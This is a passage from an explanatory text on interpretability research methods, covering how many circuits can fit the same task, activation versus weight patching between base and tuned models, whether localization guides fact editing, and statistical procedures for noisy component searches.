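A circuit's score can also depend on whether its units are edges or components. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared this with keeping only the selected edges. For the edges shared by every condition in its largest model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher when all the outgoing edges were kept, so most of that performance came from edges the search had not selected.

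### Several circuits on the same prompts

There can be more than one answer even when the prompts, the units and the test are fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one network, which computes XOR with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

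They also looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is on, but not both", or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first", which are different algorithms with the same output. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 consistent readings.

The figure of 85 overstates the number of separate locations. A circuit only had to be accurate to count, so some of the 85 may share the same working core and differ only in unnecessary parts. Requiring minimality would remove those parts, but even subset-minimal circuits need not be unique.

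The median number of explanations, each a combination of circuit and reading, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced this number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The whole network has at least as many, provided its earlier layers contain any valid circuit.

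#### Two circuits for IOI

A researcher can't check every circuit in a language model, but can search for one that avoids the edges of a circuit already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 by training a mask over the edges, then training another with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. They replaced everything outside the circuit being tested with zeros, which made the test strict in one respect.

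The two IOI circuits, A and B, have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Each circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The study also found a circuit of three edges, and could find good alternatives after excluding any one of those edges.

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist when the model runs normally, unlike backups, which researchers notice only after removing a component. Their results are better evidence that the alternatives exist than that the intact model uses them. Deleting circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, along with the rest of the model, but accuracy drops to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between two names. Either B depends on the 96 shared edges, or the edges outside both circuits interfere with it. Training the masks on the task may also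 have assembled combinations of edges that can do the task alone but contribute little in the full network.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control without being the only valid one. Either A or B will do for someone who wants a small subnetwork that performs IOI, but accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them if the goal is to learn how GPT-2 normally performs it.

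### Where a signal passes and where it is produced

Researchers can also use fine-tuning to locate a behaviour. The tuned model has the same architecture as its base model but different weights, so a researcher can give both models the same text and copy activations from one to the other. This method compares a tuned and an untuned model instead of a clean and a corrupted prompt.

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) copied activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, one layer at a time, using 80 pairs of answers that people had marked as preferred or rejected. The metric was the log probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Copying had the most effect in the middle layers, around layer 8 of 16. At layer 9, four directions in the activations were enough to reproduce the effect of copying them in full.

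A second analysis used the distance between the two models' activations at each layer to predict the gain. It kept only layer 8 as a predictor, which agrees with the patching, but the coefficient was negative, so larger distances at that layer went with smaller gains. This is odd if tuning added the preference there. The small effect reported for late layers is also puzzling. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream after the last layer, the base model should behave almost exactly like the tuned one. A much larger effect from patching the middle layers would then mean the patched model overshoots the tuned one, possibly because it is in an unnatural state. The finding of a single location is tentative because it rests on one pair of models and 80 examples.

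Even a clean result would not show where the preference originates, because the activations at layer 8 include what all the earlier layers have added. For example, suppose tuning changes the weights of neuron A so that it outputs 1 instead of 0. Head B, whose weights are the same in both models, copies A's output to the answer.

| Change to the base model | Output of A | Output of B | Behaviour appears |
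|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No |
| Copy A's activation from the tuned model | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Copy B's activation | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Copy A's weights | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Copy B's weights | 0 | 0 | No |

Copying activations gives a yes for both components. Copying weights gives a yes only for the one that tuning changed.

#### Swapping weights

*Weight Patching* applies this idea to instruction following in several pairs of base and tuned models. Its main example is an instruction to answer in capital letters. The study first finds a direction for the instruction by averaging the difference between the tuned model's activations with and without it. If *F* measures how closely a model's activation at a chosen layer matches that direction, the effect of component *c* is

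effect(*c*) = [*F*(base with *c*'s tuned weights) − *F*(base)] / [*F*(tuned) − *F*(base)]

In Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed mainly to neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Ablating the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. The study concludes that early neurons produce the signal, middle heads gather and route it, and later neurons turn it into output.

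A further check traced the 20 highest-ranked heads back to the neurons that supply them. On average across six instructions, 35% of those neurons matched the ones found directly by copying weights. For the best-matching head, the figure was 54%. Different instructions followed the same three stages but used largely different components, so the division into stages is a more stable finding than any list of neurons.

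"Source" here means a source of the difference between the two models, so a component that the behaviour needs but that tuning left unchanged scores zero. If tuning changed two components that have an effect only together, copying the weights of just one may do nothing, just as denoising only one input of an AND gate may not restore its output.

Exact testing is also slow. Testing every neuron in Llama-2-13B this way took about 20 days on three GPUs. A gradient estimate took 28 seconds, but it matched the exact test on only 49% of the top 1,000 neurons.

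### The located layer and the best layer to edit

If a model stores a fact in a particular layer, that layer seems the obvious place to change it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to apply ROME, their method for rewriting a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. They traced each fact, edited it at nine different layers and measured success as

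(probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made, edits succeeded slightly less often where tracing found a stronger effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

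Average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so failures at the last layer probably account for most of the variation behind these percentages, leaving little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts. Layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average in those tests, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship between tracing and editing success was strongest when the edit had to produce the right answer from a prompt with noise added to the subject, as in tracing.

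Hase and colleagues' explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing finds where the model carries the fact on a particular run, not where new weights would change the answer. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. It correctly pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

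Later work gives mixed support for choosing weights by location. Li and Subramani point out another risk, that an edit aimed at one fact may affect other behaviour if many tasks share the same MLPs. *Weight Patching* is more encouraging, although it merges models rather than editing facts. It combined versions of Llama-2-13B tuned for instructions, mathematics and code, giving each version more influence over the components where its weights had scored highest. This produced the best average performance among the methods compared. The scores may have been useful because they came from changing weights, which is also what merging does.

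### Which claims of location hold up

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "This circuit is enough for the behaviour" | It can hold when only the words change, but often fails when the form of the prompt does. |
| "This is the circuit for the behaviour" | It can fail even on the original prompts, because other circuits may pass the same test. |
| "This component is specific to the behaviour" | It needs a comparison with other tasks, which most heads and whole MLPs fail. Neurons do better, but few recur across prompts. |
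| "Training put the behaviour here" | Copying activations can't establish it. Copying weights can, relative to a particular base model. |
| "This is the best place to change the behaviour" | It needs trial changes at several places. |

Claims about the role of a group of heads seem to hold up better than lists of edges. In the standard mechanism for the copying task, previous token heads record which word came before each position, and induction heads use that record to find the word to copy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found 85–100% of this mechanism in the core shared by all conditions. In the largest model, the core included all 25 heads with an induction head's attention pattern, although two searches on the same kind of words agreed on fewer than half of the edges.

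## How should a procedure be designed when any test can be wrong?

In a binary search over GPT-2 small's 144 heads, eight tests that are each right 95% of the time all come out right only 66% of the time, if their errors are independent. Running each test three times and taking the majority answer makes a single test right with probability

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993

and all eight right 94% of the time. This takes 24 runs, or about 17 on average if the researcher does the third run only when the first two disagree. A majority of five raises the figure to 99%, for up to 40 runs.

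Each repeat of a test needs new prompts. A model given the same prompt and patch computes the same numbers, so an identical run adds no information.

### Errors that recur in every run

New prompts help only with errors that vary from sample to sample. On the IOI task, for example, other heads compensate for the name movers on new prompts too, so a majority vote would return the same wrong "no". If four of the five percentage points of error are systematic in this way, each test is right at most 96% of the time, however often the researcher repeats it, and all eight are right at most 72% of the time.

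Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in sorting. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025), Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues consider comparisons that are wrong with a fixed probability and give the same answer every time they are repeated. Perfect sorting is then impossible, but if the error rate is below 25%, their algorithm puts all *n* items within a distance proportional to log *n* of their correct places, with high probability. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018) contrasts this with errors that change on each attempt, where repeating every comparison and taking the majority answer sorts perfectly with high probability.

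Approximate sorting works because comparisons between different pairs have independent errors. The equivalent for a network is to change the test, for example by using another replacement value or by denoising instead of noising. But different tests can share a cause of error, as correlated probes do. The backup heads can compensate for the name movers under zero, mean and resample ablation. The second test therefore has to remove the suspected cause, in this case by ablating the backup heads as well.

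### Searches that keep every candidate

Noisy binary search gives every candidate a probability instead of discarding half the candidates after each test. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of getting that answer if that candidate were the cause, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It then picks the next test to split the total probability as evenly as possible.

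Suppose that one of four components, A, B, C and D, causes the behaviour, and each answer is right 95% of the time:

| Answers so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A and B together: no | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| C: no | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 86.4% |
| D: no | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

An ordinary binary search would have stopped at D after two answers. The third answer contradicts the other two, because one of the four must be the cause. Any of the three answers could be wrong, so the probabilities return to their starting values and the search continues.

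The researcher can also allow for the possibility that no component causes the behaviour alone. If this possibility and each of the four components start with a probability of 20%, the same three answers raise the probability that no component acts alone to 83%, because only then can all three answers be right. The researcher should then test combinations of components.

Google uses this idea to find which code change broke a software test. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that allows for tests that sometimes fail by chance. The search assigns a probability to each change and to the possibility that none of them is responsible. Changes to files closely connected to the failing test start with higher probabilities. The search treats a pass as always reliable, so a pass rules out all the changes up to that point, while a failure only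 shifts the probabilities. A network search could likewise use different error rates for yes and no answers.

They compared this method with ordinary binary search on 13,600 failures, about 40% of which had no culprit. When there was a culprit, binary search without repeats found it 96.1% of the time, and the best version of the new method found it 97.5% of the time. The improvement was much larger for failures that had happened by chance. Adding more repeats to the binary search eventually increased the number of test runs with little gain in accuracy. The comparison may favour the new method somewhat, because the culprits in the dataset came from Google's own use of that method, although extensive reruns had confirmed them.

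#### The extra cost

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, show that for *n* candidates and an error rate *p*, the main part of the cost is

log₂ *n* / *I*(*p*), where *I*(*p*) = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*I*(*p*) is the information in one answer, measured in bits. It is 1 if the answers are always right and 0 if they are no better than coin tosses.

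| Error rate | Information per answer | Tests for 144 heads, main part only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 7.2 |
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 14 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 26 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 247 |

The search needs further tests to make its answer reliable. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, cite a 1974 formula that includes them. For 144 heads, a 5% error rate and a 94% chance of success, it guarantees an average of no more than 22 tests. Repeating each test two or three times takes about 17, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer the more complicated method at this size. In Gretta and Price's simulations, a search based on probabilities needed fewer tests than repetition from about 1,000 candidates upwards, and for a billion candidates repetition needed 2.3 times as many. There can be that many candidates when every neuron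 at every token position counts separately.

Backtracking is another way to recover from a wrong answer. The search checks the group it has chosen before going further, and returns to the previous split if later answers contradict the choice. The method is easy to understand, but Gretta and Price estimate that the version with a mathematical guarantee would need more tests than plain repetition for any realistic number of candidates.

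These methods depend on their assumptions about errors. If a systematic error gives the same wrong answer three times, a search that treats the answers as independent lowers the probability of the correct half from 50% to about 0.015%. The error rate also varies, because a group whose effect is close to the threshold gives an almost random answer. Gretta and Price allow for this, but they assume that the chance of a yes never falls as the search moves along its list, which for a network is a form of monotonicity. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (Teo and Scarlett, 2021) uses noisy binary search within a group-testing method to find several causes.

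### Bounding what a search has missed

A search that tests only the most promising components needs some check on the rest. A non-significant result for a component isn't enough, because a noisy test can easily miss a large effect. Kramár and colleagues include a check with AtP\*, their gradient method for ranking components, that reverses the usual question. It assumes that a large effect remains and looks for evidence against it:

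1. Rank the components with AtP\* and set aside the top ones, such as the first 1,024, for individual testing.
2. Noise a random subset of the remaining components on a random pair of prompts, and record the change in the metric. Include each component with a small probability *p*, such as 1% or 3%.
3. Repeat this many times. For each component, subtract the average change in the runs without it from the average change in the runs with it.
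4. Choose a size of effect θ. For each component, calculate the p-value for the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ in either direction.
5. Take the largest of these p-values.
6. Find the smallest θ for which the largest p-value is still below the chosen limit, such as 1%. This θ is the bound on any effect the search has missed.

Step 4 uses Welch's t-test, which allows the runs with and without the component to vary by different amounts. The test statistic is

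*t* = (θ − |difference|) / standard error

where the standard error measures the uncertainty in the difference. With many runs and a confidence level of 99%, each component's bound is roughly |difference| + 2.33 standard errors, and the overall bound is the largest of these. For example, a component with a difference of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01 has a bound of about 0.043. More runs would reduce the standard error and tighten the bound.

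Taking the largest p-value removes the need to correct for the number of components. The procedure misses a large effect only if it wrongly clears the component that has it, and the chance of that is at most 1%, however many other components there are.

In one experiment on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the largest missed effect appeared fairly early in sampling. In another, there was no large missed effect, and the bound kept falling as runs accumulated.

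Like the random-subset search, the bound assumes that effects are approximately additive, and interactions bias it in the same way. With *p* = 1%, interactions that add up to −50 would cancel an effect of 0.5. The test also assumes that the measurements are roughly normally distributed, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that resampling the data may be more reliable.

Even a correct bound covers only what each component does alone in an intact model, so a bound close to zero can be correct for a perfect backup.

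### A selection with rules fixed in advance

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) gives a full example of a search in which each stage checks the one before it. The search used Qwen2.5-7B and prompts that listed three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and then repeated one of the letters. After "B", the model should favour "blue" over "red" and "green". The metric was the logit of the right answer minus a type of average of the other two logits.

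In the first attempt, the model chose the right one of the three answers on 92.97% of prompts. Erramilli had required 95%, so he stopped before looking at any heads. For the second attempt, he kept the requirement but restricted the study to prompts that the model answered correctly by a clear margin. Of 3,072 new prompts, 85% qualified. He divided 1,536 of them into separate sets for different stages, without using their scores.

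The search then followed four steps that Erramilli had fixed beforehand:

1. Rank all 784 heads by how much more attention they pay to the right answer than to the other two.
2. Ablate each of the top 32 alone on a separate set of prompts, using mean replacement values.
3. Select heads by the lower end of the plausible range for their effects, with at most two from any layer. This gave eight heads in six layers.
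4. Ablate all eight together on 256 new prompts, and compare the damage with that from eight matched control heads.

Each control came from the same layer as a selected head and shared its keys and values, which help determine where a head attends and what it copies. Erramilli also matched the heads on output size, and he chose the controls without looking at the effects of ablating them.

| Replacement value | Fall in the metric, selected heads | Fall in the metric, control heads |
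|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.454 | 0.170 |
| Zero | 4.080 | 0.528 |

With mean replacement, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 3.05 to 3.52, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The steps protect against different mistakes. Checking first that the model does the task avoids a search for the cause of a behaviour that is barely there. Ranking heads by attention reduces the number of ablations from 784 to 32, and the ablations then rule out heads that attend to the right word but don't affect the answer.

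New prompts matter because the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect. If 32 heads had no effect and each measurement had a standard error of 0.1, the largest result would average about 0.2. Using the lower end of the range in step 3 gives less weight to lucky results, and the final set of prompts provides a fresh measurement of the selected heads. The controls show how much damage comes from ablating any eight heads in the same places. Repeating the comparison with zeros as the replacement value checks that the result doesn't depend on one choice of value.

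The first step is the weak point because it could miss a head that helps without attending to the right answer, such as one that passes information to another head. Such a head could rank below the top 32, and no later step would recover it. Running Kramár and colleagues' check on the other 752 heads could put an upper bound on such losses. The controls were also a fairly easy comparison, since Erramilli chose heads that showed little of the relevant attention pattern. Because he tested the eight heads as a group, the confirmation doesn't show that every one is necessary.

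Erramilli then ablated all 256 combinations of the eight heads. He fitted two models to half of the combinations and used them to predict the rest. The first model added up the heads' separate effects and had an average error of 0.121. The second also included an interaction for each pair of heads, which cut the error to 0.040, so even a well-confirmed list of heads leaves out much of how they work together.

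### Correcting for many tests

If a researcher tests 144 heads that have no effect, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, about seven will appear to matter. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes two standard corrections. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of even one false positive. For 144 heads and an overall limit of 5%, each head needs a p-value below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035.

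The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no more than 0.05 × rank/144, and accepts every head up to that point. If 20 heads pass, about one may be a false positive.

The less strict correction suits the early stages of a search, because later tests can remove a false positive but cannot recover a head the search has discarded. The stricter correction suits final claims. Henderson and colleagues, for example, ran 276 significance tests to compare their search methods and required a p-value below one in a million for each.

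Neither correction removes systematic errors or accounts for a researcher who keeps checking the results and stops at the first significant one. Checking five times during an experiment, each time with a 5% significance threshold, raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses this problem in interpretability research, where researchers often scan many components and choose each test based on the last result. It uses measures of uncertainty that stay valid no matter when the researcher stops.

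Choices about the analysis are harder to correct for because nobody counts them. A researcher who tries three metrics and four replacement values has 12 chances to find a circuit, even if the paper describes only one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence for circuits doesn't hold up when the analysis is changed in equally defensible ways. Fixing the choices in advance prevents the researcher from picking the most favourable result, but the researcher still has to try the alternatives afterwards to find out whether the result depends on those choices.

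### A protocol for an unknown behaviour

The following sequence combines these precautions for a researcher who doesn't yet know which components matter:

1. Choose the prompts, metric, replacement value and threshold before testing any components. Check that the intact model shows the behaviour, and keep some prompts for the final confirmation.
2. Split the candidates into two branches, A and B. Test A by both noising and denoising, using several samples of prompts.
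3. Do the same for B, even if A already looks like the answer.
4. Noise both branches together and compare the result with their separate effects.
5. Decide which branch to split next, and keep a record of the other one so that the search can return to it.
6. When only a few components are left, test them on the reserved prompts against matched controls. Repeat the test with a second replacement value, and estimate the largest effect that the search could have missed outside the selected group.
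7. Report each branch as a yes, a no or undecided.

The metric in step 1 should match what the researcher wants to do with the result. Removing one group of heads might lower the logit difference by 1 on every prompt, while removing another has no effect on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest. Both groups have the same average effect, but only removing the first changes the behaviour predictably. In an experiment on the IOI task, Erramilli wanted to lower the logit difference by 1 on each prompt. Choosing heads by their predicted error on individual prompts gave an actual error 18.5% lower than choosing them by their predicted average effect.

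The noising results determine where the search goes next. In this table, "yes" means that the behaviour breaks:

| A noised | B noised | Both noised | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Search A first. B may still contain backups. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Search both branches. |
| No | No | Yes | Search each branch with the other one noised, since either may be enough. |
| Yes | No | No | Call the result undecided. Noising B seems to undo the damage from noising A. |

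Denoising then shows whether either branch alone can restore the behaviour. If only the two together can, the search should keep both.

Even with the extra tests, the search can take fewer measurements than testing every head separately. Noising A and B together is the same as noising the group they came from, which the researcher already did at the previous split, so each split needs four new measurements, two for each branch. A search that follows one branch through eight splits needs 32 measurements, while testing all 144 heads separately in both directions would take 288. The saving shrinks whenever the search has to follow both branches.

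The final report can classify each effect by whether its confidence interval lies above, below or across the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, an interval from 0.25 to 0.35 is a yes, one from 0.02 to 0.11 is a no, and one from 0.12 to 0.28 is undecided. More prompts may settle an undecided result, but they won't help when two precise tests disagree. In that case, the researcher should report both results and look for an interaction.

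Name mover 9.6 is one such case, because denoising suggests that the head helps with the IOI task and noising suggests that it does harm. The head should be recorded as "undecided" at this stage, and the next test is to remove it together with the heads that compensate for it.
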